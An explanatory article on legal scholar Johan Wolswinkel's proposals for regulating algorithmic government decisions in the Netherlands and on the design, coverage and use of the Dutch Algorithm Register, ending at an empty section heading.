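# Johan Wolswinkel on transparency of government algorithms, and the Dutch Algorithm Register

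## Why did the Netherlands want a public register of government algorithms?

An algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. An algorithm is a specified, finite series of instructions that turns input into output. It can be a simple calculation that sets the amount of a benefit, or a model that has learned patterns from data. The Dutch government put its national Algorithm Register (Algoritmeregister) online on 21 December 2022. That day, the responsible state secretary told parliament in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022) that transparency about the state's use of algorithms still often fell short. Judges had raised the problem more than five years earlier.

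Johan Wolswinkel, a legal scholar in this debate, has held the chair of administrative law, market and data at Tilburg University since November 2018. According to his profile, *prof.mr.dr. Johan Wolswinkel*, he trained in both law and mathematics and is a deputy judge in Rotterdam. His inaugural lecture on 17 January 2020 was about how administrative law, which developed around paper and officials, should deal with automated decisions. According to Tilburg University's *Interaction needed between analog and digital administrative law* (2020), he saw algorithms partly as a threat, but thought citizens might in some cases even have a right to an algorithmic decision, as protection against arbitrary treatment. He later argued for legislation.

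### How an algorithm enters a decision

Some government decisions involve no official at all. *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018) gives the example of traffic fines that follow automatically from number-plate recognition. The Social Insurance Bank also grants child benefit automatically. It takes a new decision every year, and software calculates the amount from facts such as the number and ages of the children.

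The Council of State advises the government on bills, and one of its divisions is the highest general administrative court. In *Digitalisering wetgeving en bestuursrechtspraak*, the Council of State (2021) described the steps behind such a decision. The software uses data that the public body already holds, along with data from public registers, other agencies and the applicant. It applies rules of the form "if x, then y" to these data to produce the decision. This is a rule-based algorithm, which means that people wrote out its rules in advance.

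In other cases, the software does only part of the work. It may gather all the information an official needs to make a decision, or calculate one part of a larger decision, such as the noise contours around a planned road. It may also search data for patterns and produce a risk score. An official reads the score and may open an investigation, which may or may not lead to a decision. People selected for a check this way are probably the least able to notice the algorithm, because they may never learn why they were inspected, whereas people who are fined receive a letter they can contest.

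Statistics Netherlands surveyed public bodies about their use of algorithms in 2018. Verboeket and Van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, a chapter on Dutch law, report that 48% of the responding bodies used them, including 63% of ministries and 50% of municipalities. The most common use was detecting risks, such as likely early school leavers, fraudsters and subsiding foundations. Many respondents stressed that an official always reviewed the outcome.

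Nobody had a complete inventory of government algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending, reported in 2021 that fully automatic decisions occurred only in simple administrative acts with no impact on citizens. The Council of State doubted this with good reason, since decisions on fines and child benefit are automatic and directly change what people owe or receive. If the state's auditor could miss these, ordinary citizens had little chance of finding out which algorithms the government used.

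Even a citizen who knows that an algorithm played a part in a decision may not be able to understand how it worked. *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, a note that the Rathenau Instituut, a technology-assessment institute, wrote for the Dutch Senate, explains why. People can in principle understand a rule-based system, because people programmed it. But a private supplier may hold intellectual property in the software, and programmers make choices of their own when they turn a statute into code. Dutch law on seizing a debtor's income contains exact amounts and formulas, which programmers can copy almost literally. But when a rule allows a permit to be withdrawn for serious defects, someone has to decide which defects are serious enough, and if a programmer decides, parliament never sees the choice.

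Systems that learn from data are even harder to understand. Their developers can read and change the code but have only a limited view of how the system weighs its criteria.

Errors also spread from one government body to another. The Rathenau Instituut describes how one wrong entry in the police number-plate file can lead officers to stop the same driver repeatedly. The mistake may have started at the driving-test agency, the vehicle authority or a municipality, and the citizen often has to notice it and object.

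### The cases behind the demand

The first of these cases concerned nitrogen. Under a national programme to protect nature areas, a ministerial regulation required authorities to use a computer model, AERIUS Calculator, when deciding on permits for activities that emit nitrogen. Under the rules set out in the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a project could go ahead without a permit if the model's result was below 1 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year, or below 0.05 mol where little room for further deposition remained. An environmental group challenged the permits of six farms.

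Most of the ruling of 17 May 2017 deals with European nature law, but part of it concerns whether outsiders could know the choices, data and assumptions in the programme and in AERIUS. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal commentators had overlooked this part, in which the court laid down a duty of active disclosure. As Verboeket and Van den Brink summarise the case law, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions available fully, promptly and without being asked, in a way that third parties can use. Otherwise the decision becomes a black box that citizens cannot challenge on equal terms and judges cannot review.

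A second AERIUS ruling, of 18 July 2018, made the duty more manageable. The court distinguished the input a user enters for one decision from the standard dataset the model applies to everyone. For the case-specific input, the authority must at least make clear which choices it made. It does not have to publish the whole standard dataset in advance. But if a party needs some of the data for an appeal and, where possible, specifies which, the authority must supply the relevant data.

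The two rulings gave a right only to litigants. According to the Council of State, Dutch public bodies make many millions of decisions a year, and people lodge about 2.5 million objections and bring roughly 100,000 court cases against them. Someone who does not know that a model was used has no reason to ask for its assumptions.

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked data from various government files to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The decision to use such a system cannot itself be challenged in an administrative court, so SyRI's opponents went to the civil court, where organisations can also sue on behalf of a group. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against the state. According to the Rathenau Instituut, the court found that the public interest in detecting fraud did not balance the intrusion on citizens' rights.

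The judgment tied openness about algorithms to the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Secrecy could therefore help to end a whole system, as well as being a procedural defect in an individual case. In the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Ouwehand c.s*, Ouwehand, Marijnissen and colleagues (2021) wrote that the ministry had to stop using SyRI because the court could not check how it worked.

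The childcare benefits scandal was by far the most important politically. The tax authority had wrongly labelled parents who received childcare benefit as fraudsters, sometimes over small errors, and tens of thousands of them fell into serious financial trouble. In November 2021 members of parliament were still describing debts, psychological suffering and evictions, and most victims had yet to receive compensation.

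It is harder to say how much of this was the fault of an algorithm. Ouwehand and colleagues held that automatic risk selection had played a large part in labelling parents as fraudsters. The House of Representatives rejected their motion, but the motion called for the withdrawal of a bill on data sharing, so the vote does not establish the cause. The Rathenau Instituut also points to the benefits legislation, which left no room to treat individual cases differently. A register would not have changed that, but it might have exposed the risk model earlier if the entry had openly described the data the model used.

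### What the law required in 2021

The judges in the AERIUS cases had to rely on general principles because there were few statutory rules on automated decisions. The General Administrative Law Act (Awb), the main statute on decisions by public bodies, neither defined automated decisions nor prohibited them. It defines a decision as a written act by a public body with legal effect under public law, which is broad enough to cover a computer's output. The prevailing view was that public bodies could choose their own tools unless a specific law provided otherwise, so they did not need a general statutory power to use algorithms.

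The government had defended this freedom in its explanatory notes to the Dutch act that implements European privacy law, which the Council of State quotes. It argued that requiring a specific legal basis for every automated decision would freeze the development of public services. It also argued that a human adds nothing where a statute leaves almost nothing to judge, as with child benefit or a speeding fine. That is fair for simple calculations, but it does not apply to a risk score, which involves judgment.

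Two duties in the Awb did apply to algorithms. Under Article 3:2 a public body must prepare its decisions with care, which includes gathering the relevant facts, and under Article 3:46 it must give sound reasons for them. The AERIUS disclosure duty rests on these provisions. But their drafters had human officials in mind, and neither article mentions data, models or code. In an advice of August 2018, published in the Staatscourant (2018), the Council of State had already warned that citizens would increasingly face decisions made without any human involvement, and it wanted a stricter reading of the duty to give reasons. Seven years later the government acknowledged, in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Analyse opbrengst internetconsultatie reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (2025), that the Awb's norms had not been designed specifically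 for algorithms.

The other obvious candidate was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but its transparency rules apply only when a public body processes personal data. Data about nitrogen falling on a peat bog is not personal, so the GDPR offers little to someone who wants to contest the assumptions in AERIUS.

The GDPR's protection has gaps even where personal data are involved. Article 22 provides safeguards for wholly automated decisions, but the Dutch legislature made a general exception for those that involve no profiling, provided that the public body takes suitable measures to protect the people concerned. According to the Rathenau Instituut, the GDPR leaves unclear which safeguards apply to partly automated decisions, which make up much of the government's algorithmic decision-making. If an official reads a risk score before acting, that may be enough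 to take the case outside Article 22.

In 2021 the Ministry of Justice and Security also issued guidelines on the use of algorithms. Public bodies were to follow them or explain why they had not. None of these rules gave the public a general overview of the algorithms in use.

### Two motions in parliament

On 19 January 2021 the House debated the findings of its inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal. Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, asked the government to stop using nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in any risk model. They thought removing a nationality field was not enough, because a model can build a discriminatory profile from a postcode or even an IP address. So they also asked for a register describing which algorithms the government uses, for what purpose and with which datasets, so that everyone could watch for discrimination.

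The House adopted the motion on 26 January, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*. Parties from the Socialist Party to the conservative-liberal VVD and the Christian Democratic CDA supported it. A later state secretary named Klaver's motion as part of the reason the register exists, in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

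On 28 October 2021, Dassen, Leijten and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s*, asked the government to make public bodies use the announced register, an obligation that Klaver and the other signatories had not asked for. Dassen and colleagues also mentioned discrimination, but put more weight on giving people subject to a decision meaningful information about its logic, so that those people could hold the government to account. That is a lot to expect of a register, because an entry can describe what a system does in general but cannot explain why it flagged a particular parent's file.

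This motion also passed, on 2 November 2021, but with a different majority. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen Begroting Binnenlandse Zaken 2022*, the VVD and the CDA, which had both voted for a register in January, opposed making it compulsory. The right-wing PVV had voted against the register in January but supported making it compulsory. None of the three parties explained its vote.

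## What did Wolswinkel recommend?

Between those two votes, on 12 October 2021, Wolswinkel appeared before the justice committee of the Senate, the upper house of the Dutch parliament. In a three-page note and in testimony, he advised parliament to make rules for algorithmic decisions and put them in the Awb. Above all, he said, citizens should know when a public body uses an algorithm to decide about them, and how it works. He did not mention an algorithm register in the note or the testimony, although the House had already voted for one.

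### Why he wanted parliament to act

In *Algoritmische besluitvorming door de overheid*, Wolswinkel called leaving disclosure to the courts, instead of legislating, a second-best solution. After the AERIUS ruling, the Supreme Court had applied the same disclosure duty to fully automated tax decisions. But a judge reviews one use of an algorithm after the event, whereas with a statute public bodies and citizens can know the rules in advance.

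He also thought that some of the choices were political. The general principles of administrative law neither forbid automated decisions nor settle how much explanation a citizen deserves. In his testimony, printed in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2021), he described these principles as a minimum and said that legislation could raise the standard. He added that very few cases about automated decisions reach the courts, so how the law develops depends on which disputes happen to come up. Meanwhile, officials have to guess whether a ruling on someone else's system applies to theirs.

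Senator Dittrich, of the liberal party D66, asked how a statute could be more specific than the principles. Wolswinkel answered that case law requires a public body to disclose information "in time" and "in a suitable way", and that a statute could set how far in advance and through which medium. He thought it would already help to write into law the unwritten duty to tell people that an automated decision exists.

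He also did not want to leave the rules to the administration. The Ministry of Justice and Security had guidelines, but municipalities struggled to apply them, and the government thought the guidelines were not settled enough to become law. Wolswinkel acknowledged the fear that legislation cannot keep up with technology, but replied that without legislation public bodies do not know which rules to follow and citizens do not know their rights. This does not fully answer the objection, because rules too unsettled for a statute do not become settled when parliament enacts them. It better supports a short statute that sets a few firm duties and leaves the detail to guidelines. Wolswinkel came close to this when he suggested giving such guidelines a stronger legal status.

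Wolswinkel recognised that SyRI complicates his case. It had a statutory basis with some safeguards, but the court found the safeguards insufficient. He concluded that parliament must look critically at algorithms whether or not a bill mentions them.

Finally, he argued that the Dutch legislature should ask what it should add to European law, because the GDPR left gaps and the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Wolswinkel (2022) gave more specific reasons in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, a study for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The proposed act focused on high-risk AI systems, although public bodies would use other systems too, and it put most duties on the providers of systems rather than their users. But he also noted that EU member states have a duty of sincere cooperation, which in practice stops them from passing laws at odds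 with the proposed act and so limits how far national law could fill the gaps.

He told the senators that legislation could improve the technology as well. Developers have little reason to make a system explainable if the law accepts that it is a black box, but they have a reason if public bodies may not use it until someone can explain it. He gave no example of a system that had improved for this reason. The effect seems plausible for software built for the Dutch state, but less so for a product sold worldwide.

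### Algorithms or AI?

The Senate had organised its hearings around artificial intelligence. Wolswinkel suggested widening the subject to all algorithmic decision-making, from fairly simple calculations to deep learning, in which a system learns through many hidden layers of calculation. In all of these, he said, the computer plays a larger part in the decision and the human perhaps a smaller one.

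The wider scope covers the systems that the Dutch government uses most. A law limited to machine learning would leave out rule-based systems such as those for traffic fines and child benefit. These systems can also be hard to understand. In its closing note on the hearings, *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming*, the Rathenau Instituut pointed out that some rule-based systems are so large that officials cannot easily explain a particular decision, and that nobody may have documented the design choices. In an article on algorithms in government supervision, al Khatib and Lokin also found that public bodies to some extent disclose too little even about fairly uncontroversial algorithms.

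Which algorithms an AI-only law would leave out depends on its definition of AI. Wolswinkel remarked at the hearing that the European Commission's proposed definition covered practically everything. The Dutch government had objected to that breadth because applying all the requirements to so many systems would be a heavy burden.

The same objection applies to his own proposal. A law on all algorithms would cover a simple fee calculation as well as a fraud model, and if both needed the same paperwork, officials would spend much of their time documenting harmless calculations. In the Council of Europe study, Wolswinkel warned that a single approach might not suit such different systems. At the hearing he said that the requirements could depend on whether a decision is fully automated and how deeply it affects fundamental rights. The sensible reading is that a basic duty to inform should apply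 widely and more demanding duties should apply to fewer systems, though he did not work this out.

His proposal covers many kinds of technology but applies only to decisions, so it would probably not help someone who is inspected because of a risk score if no decision follows.

Wolswinkel also wanted parliament to settle the vocabulary, because the many guidelines and frameworks used conflicting terms. His own use of "algorithmic" changed too. In *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a discussion paper on the Awb published on Internetconsultatie.nl, two ministries took their definition of an algorithm from his inaugural lecture. They reported that in the lecture he used "algorithmic" for decisions that follow a set of instructions without a computer, and "automated" for decisions made with one. In the note to the Senate, "algorithmic" covers the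 whole range of automated decisions.

The older usage makes some sense, because officials also follow fixed steps. According to Advocatie, a news site for lawyers, Wolswinkel suggested in the law journal Ars Aequi that courts could demand the same openness about data, assumptions and choices when no computer is involved.

### What would be in the law?

At the hearing Wolswinkel went through four things that a law could regulate. He called them the Council of State's "wish list", which he said he had found partly by reading between the lines of its 2021 publication. All four should therefore not be treated as his own recommendations.

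The clearest case is a right to information, under which public bodies would have to tell citizens, without being asked, that they face an automated decision. Wolswinkel called this very important, and his note points to foreign laws with such duties, so it is fair to say he endorsed it. The Council of State had gone further in its 2018 advice in the Staatscourant. It wanted each decision to explain which decision rules the public body had used and which data it had taken from other bodies.

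He was less definite about compulsory impact assessments, which would require public bodies to check an algorithm's likely effects before using it, much as they already do for privacy. Wolswinkel linked the idea to the duty to prepare decisions carefully, but there is little basis for presenting it as his demand. He put it to the senators as a question, the Rathenau Instituut credited other experts at the hearings with the related proposals, and the ministries did not include impact assessments in their list of the Council of State's recommendations.

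He asked whether some AI decisions should always involve a person. The Rathenau Instituut cites him for the option of banning certain decisions by AI systems that are hard to explain, which is a little stronger than what he said. In his note, he told parliament that it had to choose whether to rule out some uses, without saying which. When a senator asked about deep learning, he said parliament could either accept less explanation or forbid the technique until someone can explain the results. He was reluctant to give up the demand for an explanation, but did not commit to a ban.

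The last item was help for the courts, such as easier access for citizens or new powers for judges to assess automated systems. In his note, Wolswinkel urged parliament to consider strengthening the courts' tools, but he named no specific power.

He was firmer about private suppliers, which were not on the list. He said a public body cannot refuse to explain a decision because a company built the software. Municipalities, he noted, often rely on private firms' models to value homes for local tax. The Supreme Court allows this, but the municipality must still give residents insight into the choices, data and assumptions behind a valuation so that they can dispute it. In extreme cases, he said, a public body might have to develop the system itself or make its code open source.

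### The Belgian and French models

In a single sentence, Wolswinkel mentioned a Belgian proposal to use the law on open government to make public bodies announce, without being asked, that they use automated decision-making. He thought it relevant because the Dutch Senate had adopted an Open Government Act the week before. The Rathenau Instituut later wrote that Belgium already had such a duty and cited him among its sources, but at the hearing he spoke only of a proposal.

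He described France's existing rules in more detail. The Law for a Digital Republic, adopted in 2016, added duties to the French code on relations between the public and the administration. According to the Council of Europe study, a decision about an individual that rests on algorithmic processing must include an explicit notice of this. The notice must also state the purpose of the processing, the person's right to more information, how to request it, and how to go to the commission on access to administrative documents if necessary.

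If the person asks, the public body must supply four things in an intelligible form, except where the law protects a secret:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed, and where they came from;
- the parameters, and where appropriate their weights, as applied to that person's situation;
- the operations that the processing carried out.

An invented case shows what this adds to a general notice. A woman applies for a housing benefit for people whose income averaged at most €1,800 a month over the past year. She earns €1,700 a month, and in March her employer also paid her €3,600 it owed her from the year before. The software refuses the benefit.

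In a general notice, the municipality could state that it uses an algorithm to check incomes, that the data come from a payroll register, and that the limit is €1,800. This information would be true and the same for every applicant, but it would not tell an applicant who knows she earns €1,700 why she was refused.

Under the French rules, she would get a different kind of answer. It would state the algorithm's contribution, namely that the software determined the outcome and no official reviewed it. The data are twelve monthly amounts from the payroll register, including the €3,600 in March. The parameters are the €1,800 limit and a rule that counts back pay in full in the month of payment. The operations add up her income to €24,000, divide it by twelve, and compare the resulting €2,000 with the limit. She could then see that the back pay is what to dispute, because without it her average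 is €1,700 and she would have received the benefit.

Unlike her letter, the general notice can help people who never asked for an explanation. If it mentions the rule on back pay, a journalist or a welfare organisation can object on behalf of everyone the rule affects. An individual right may not help such organisations at all. French student unions asked for the algorithm and source code used to process applications through Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to higher education. In 2019 France's highest administrative court ruled that the special rules for that platform gave the unions no right to either, although applicants could ask about the criteria and the reasons for a decision.

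### General and individual explanations

Wolswinkel developed this distinction in a 2022 report for the VAR, the Dutch association for administrative law. Schuurmans (2022) summarised the report's main positions in a review, *Van xAI naar beter bestuursrecht*. A public body should in principle always be able to provide technical information, such as the source code. It should also explain in general how the model works, preferably before it takes any decisions. It should give each person a specific explanation of the individual decision, with reasons that are complete and reasonably understandable. It should be open about what its officials did as well as what the software did.

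He borrowed ideas about good explanations from research on explainable AI. People usually want to know why a body refused an application instead of granting it. They want the one or two causes that mattered, not a full account of the system or a list of probabilities, and the explanation has to suit what they already know. In a good letter, the body would tell the woman in the example that she missed the benefit because of the March back pay and would have qualified without it. The four French items contain all the information needed for that explanation, but a body could supply all four and still leave her to work out the reason herself.

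Schuurmans admired this part of the report but found a problem with the rest. Nobody can fully explain how a complex self-learning system works as a whole, so Schuurmans asked whether requiring a general explanation amounts to banning such systems. Wolswinkel answered that a body may not, in principle, use a system if it cannot give proper reasons for the decisions. Schuurmans also asked when learning algorithms would be acceptable, and whether it mattered how important the public interest was or how seriously the decisions affected people's rights. These are fair questions, because a model that estimates soil damage in a nature reserve does not raise the same concerns as one that selects families for a fraud check.

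Wolswinkel thought the standard of transparency for automated decisions should never be lower than for human ones, but did not need to be higher. But he wanted administrative law in general to become more open, with public bodies giving more information about their decisions, disclosing earlier how they make them, and giving reasons that compare one case with another.

### What other countries reported

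The Council of Europe commissioned Wolswinkel's comparative study to prepare a possible revision of *The Administration and You*, its handbook on administrative law. He reviewed the literature and used replies to sixteen questions about legislation, practice and court cases, which the Council sent to its then 47 member states on 22 December 2021. Justice ministries or similar departments in 24 states replied before the end of February 2022, but the Netherlands did not.

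Nine of the 24 had legislation on automated administrative decisions, and 20 reported no case law specifically about such decisions. This fits what he had told the senators, that few cases reach the courts.

The legislation varied a great deal. Sweden's statute allows automatic decisions without special safeguards. Germany allows fully automated decisions only where a law permits them and the authority has no discretion. A Portuguese charter of 2021 requires public bodies to tell people about algorithmic decisions that significantly affect them, and people must be able to appeal these decisions. In France, source code counts as an administrative document that citizens can request, and Lithuania also gives access to software code in some cases.

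Wolswinkel gave only one example of a public overview, a website Estonia had launched to inform the public about the government's AI applications. He wrote that the other states lacked a general overview. This is weak evidence about registers, since none of the sixteen questions was about them. He also cautioned that central ministries do not always know what happens elsewhere in their country, so they may have overlooked a city's register.

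Wolswinkel thought that other accountability mechanisms might be necessary in addition to individual legal protection, his preferred remedy, because few people have the skills to investigate an algorithm, even when they receive all the information. The literature he reviewed suggested, for example, a body of independent statistical experts. He did not propose a register. His study appeared in November 2022, five weeks before the Dutch register went online.

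### What this means for registers

In the note, the testimony and the Council of Europe study, Wolswinkel does not discuss what an algorithm register should contain, whether it should be compulsory, or how it would affect accountability. The ombudsman for the Amsterdam region asked for compulsory registration in the consultation on the Awb, according to Internetconsultatie.nl.

Some of his arguments support a register, though this is an inference. He said that parliament could choose the medium in which public bodies publish information, and a national register is an obvious choice. He wanted a general explanation of each model, preferably in advance, and a register is a practical place to put it. His note also suggests that so little was known about the government's algorithms partly because the law did not mention them. If so, a legal duty to publish would probably make more information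 public than a voluntary list would.

His work gives some idea of what an entry would need to include, such as an algorithm's purpose, its role in the decision, its data and their sources, and the rules that apply to everyone. In the invented case, the entry could state that back pay counts as income in the month an applicant receives it. It could not show that one payment in March caused a particular woman to lose her benefit, so the municipality would still have to tell her that in its letter.

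## What does the Algorithm Register record, and who uses it?

State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen set out the register's design in two letters to parliament. Under the plan in the first letter, dated 7 October 2022, each public body would describe its own algorithms and keep its own list, and the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) would build a central website where anyone could search all the descriptions at once. The register had to contain at least the high-risk algorithms, a category from the EU's draft AI Act.

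In the second letter, which came with the launch on 21 December, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties also made each body responsible for the quality of its entries. People had typed in the first entries by hand, in consultation with the bodies. Later the site would collect entries automatically from local registers, and bodies without a local register could add entries directly.

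Van Huffelen allowed exceptions in areas such as criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence and intelligence, where some secrecy is hard to avoid. But a visitor who finds nothing cannot tell whether an organisation uses no algorithm, has withheld one or has not yet registered it. Since January 2024 an organisation has at least been able to explain on its own page why it does not publish, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024).

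### The metadata standard

Government bodies describe their algorithms in a fixed set of fields, called the metadata standard, so that visitors can search and compare the entries. For the first version, the ministry used the work of an innovation project, the consortium for public control of algorithms. The consortium had drawn on the Court of Audit's framework for checking algorithms, several impact assessment methods, and existing registers such as Amsterdam's. The fields covered an algorithm's purpose, its impact, and whether the body had analysed the risks before using it. The October letter also mentioned proportionality, meaning whether the purpose justifies using the algorithm.

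Eight months before the launch, Nouws (2022) evaluated a draft of the standard in *Toekomstverkenning consortium publieke controle op algoritmes*, as part of doctoral research at Delft University of Technology. Nouws thought the fields balanced the technology, the people involved and the law well. But the draft seemed to have no place for a system's links with other datasets and algorithms, and terms such as "impact" and "human intervention" needed more precise definitions. A more basic problem was that the consortium had not decided what the register was for or who should read it. Nouws warned that a register intended only for transparency would not let people fully examine how an algorithm works.

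The Algorithm Register now has seven official goals, including more trust in government, a stronger position for citizens and more accountability. These goals do not really settle who the register is for. A parent with a question about a benefit and a researcher looking for bias need very different texts, but both have to use the same fields.

The standard changed several times in the first year. In the written questions and answers *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)*, Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen (2023) discussed fields for the algorithm's technical working and the data it uses, and an option to link to the source code. For a time, government bodies used several draft versions at the same time. The final version, Publication Standard 1.0, appeared in December 2023, and all new entries have had to follow it since February 2024. Editors could still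 update older entries in the old format, so how much an entry covered depended partly on its age.

### One entry, field by field

The Health and Youth Care Inspectorate uses an algorithm in a system called NiZo to help decide which new care providers to look at first. In April 2026 the search results in the Algorithm Register gave this information about it:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | New care providers fill in a form, which goes to the inspectorate and into NiZo. A decision tree based on business rules helps to prioritise them. |
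| Publication category | Impactful algorithms |
| Impact assessment | DPIA |
| Status | In use |
| Version of the standard | Publication Standard 1.0 |
| Last change | 16 April 2026 |

DPIA stands for data protection impact assessment, a check on privacy risks that is compulsory for some systems.

A nurse setting up a home-care business can learn from this summary that software influences how soon the inspectorate looks at her, and that it follows rules people wrote, but not which answers on the form would move her up the list. The inspectorate can explain that in general terms in the field on how the algorithm works technically, though it may not want to reveal every rule, because providers could then adapt their answers. She would have to ask the inspectorate how the decision tree handled her own form.

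The summary would give a journalist a lead, because it shows that the system is in use and that a privacy assessment exists. The journalist would have to request the assessment from the inspectorate, since bodies can tick a box for an assessment but the register did not include the assessments themselves when Open State's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) examined it. To judge whether the system works, the journalist would also need figures that the summary does not include: how many providers the system selects and how often the inspectorate then finds a problem.

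In a dispute, a judge could treat the entry as evidence that the inspectorate uses an algorithm and regards it as impactful. But to review the decision by the standard of the AERIUS rulings, the judge would need the rules themselves and the provider's answers. The entry's date shows when someone last edited the description, not when the inspectorate last changed the decision tree. The website has an archive with daily updates, where a litigant could look up what the inspectorate had told the public at an earlier date.

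### Which algorithms are impactful?

The 2022 letters did not set an upper limit on what the register should contain. In July 2023 Van Huffelen told Dekker-Abdulaziz and Azarkan that, under a first working definition, it should contain at least the AI systems that EU member states then defined as high-risk. That criterion alone would have left out many rule-based systems.

A guide that the ministry issued in November 2023 distinguishes high-risk AI from impactful algorithms. These are categories A and B in the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2025). According to Open State, a foundation that campaigns for open government, impactful algorithms are those through which the government comes into direct contact with residents, such as algorithms that help to grant or refuse a benefit or to issue a parking fine. The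 front page of the Algorithm Register uses "impactful" more broadly, to cover high-risk AI systems as well.

The register lists the NiZo decision tree as impactful, which makes sense because it affects which providers the inspectorate approaches. It lists BRUTUS, a model that forecasts bicycle traffic and calculates the effects of policy plans, under "other algorithms". BRUTUS's forecasts may lead to a new cycle path, but they do not single anyone out.

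Some classifications are harder to follow. In April 2026 a tool that analyses satellite databases to prevent radio interference was in the impactful category, while a system that automatically makes a record of hearings on citizens' objections was under "other". A mistake in that record could matter a great deal to someone contesting a decision.

On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 others. More than half the entries therefore describe algorithms outside the register's stated focus. Publishing them does no harm, but the total is a poor measure of how well the register covers the systems that matter most to people.

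### How much does the register cover?

The register opened with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations, according to ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), and half a year later it had only 123. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties reported 675 entries on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 in its letter that September, although the dashboard shows the register had passed 1,000 in July. By 5 June 2026 it had 1,450 descriptions, and 513 organisations had joined.

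One entry in the register can cover several algorithms. The Ministerie van Financiën reported in 2025 that the Tax Administration had 84 impactful algorithms and no high-risk ones. It had dealt with 39 of the 84 in 35 entries, because it combined some of them. Several entries can also describe the same software, because municipalities that buy the same product can each register it. Since February 2024 they have been able to start from a template that the supplier filled in.

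In June 2026 more than 140 of the 342 municipalities had no entries in the register, including cities that had joined it, such as Maastricht and Zwolle. Amsterdam had 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. Close to 200 municipalities had at least one entry, up from 114 in December 2024. Eleven of the twelve provinces had entries, but only two of the 25 regional public health services did. The ministries were slow to publish too. On 2 December 2024 the fifteen of them had registered 22 algorithms in total, and five had registered none. Even the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, which runs the register, reported in 2025 that only one of the 21 entries from its organisations came from the core ministry.

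These figures don't show what share of algorithms is missing, because nobody knows the total. When MPs asked in 2023 how many high-risk algorithms central government used, Van Huffelen answered that there was no overview yet and that the register would have to provide one.

In December 2024, Open State tried to estimate the share of impactful government algorithms that were in the register. It used a rule of thumb from the developers of the human rights assessment IAMA, who thought a Dutch public body had ten impactful algorithms on average. They estimated about five for a small municipality, about 20 for a larger one, and 20 to 30 for an agency that carries out policy, such as a benefits agency. Open State multiplied the average by 1,600 public bodies to get 16,000 algorithms. The register then contained 286 in the impactful category, or 1.8% of the estimated total, which Open State rounded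 to 2%.

The result depends almost entirely on the average of ten, which is an expert guess. If the true average were three, the share would be about 6%. The 16,000 also includes high-risk systems and the 286 does not, but adding the 25 high-risk entries still leaves the share just below 2%. By the same method, the 694 high-risk and impactful entries of June 2026 would be a little over 4%. Open State also cites the Court of Audit's finding that 5% of systems were in the register.

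The Tax Administration's count is better evidence because it compares published algorithms with an actual inventory. The agency had published 39 of its 84 algorithms, almost half. That is far above 2%, but a body that has made a full inventory has probably also published a larger share of its algorithms than most.

### Who uses it?

In July 2023 Van Huffelen reported that the site had received more than 10,000 visitors since its launch, an average of about 400 a week. The figure excludes people who consulted the separate registers of bodies such as Amsterdam and the employee insurance agency UWV. It also dates from when the register held 123 algorithms, so it is a poor guide to how much the register is used today.

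The interior ministry had ICTU study what early users thought of the register. In May and June 2023, ICTU held 43 video interviews with 50 people, including some from supervisory bodies, research, civil society organisations, companies and journalism. The interviewer asked them about their work and their expectations, then watched them click through the site. Only four interviews were with people taking part as citizens, so the findings mostly reflect the views of professionals, though many of them also commented as citizens.

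The summary of the study is rather positive. Most respondents, it says, found the register clear, easy to use and reliable. The counts in the appendix give a different impression:

- 27 people thought it was a good initiative and were happy with the register as it stood;
- 31 felt that its goals and audiences were unclear and that it did not yet succeed at any of its possible goals;
- 28 thought it was not yet very useful to them as citizens;
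- 28 found the texts hard to read because of abbreviations and jargon;
- 24 worried about the low number of algorithms and 18 about empty fields.

Someone can welcome a public register and still get nothing from it, and that seems to have been a common reaction. The complaint about goals and audiences is very close to the one Nouws made a year earlier.

Thirteen respondents wanted to see the decision rules and find out how an algorithm had used their own data. Eight wanted the letter announcing a decision to refer to the algorithm behind it. That would help people with a complaint, who often know which organisation they are dealing with but not what its algorithm is called. Twenty people wondered whether the register should describe the whole chain of decisions instead of separate algorithms.

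The ministry did fix several of the technical faults. In 2023 a search for the Dutch word for "parking" found nothing, although a shortened form of the word produced results. By November of that year the search engine could handle synonyms, misspellings and combinations of words. The next month visitors could also read automatic English translations of the entries.

### Empty fields and missing algorithms

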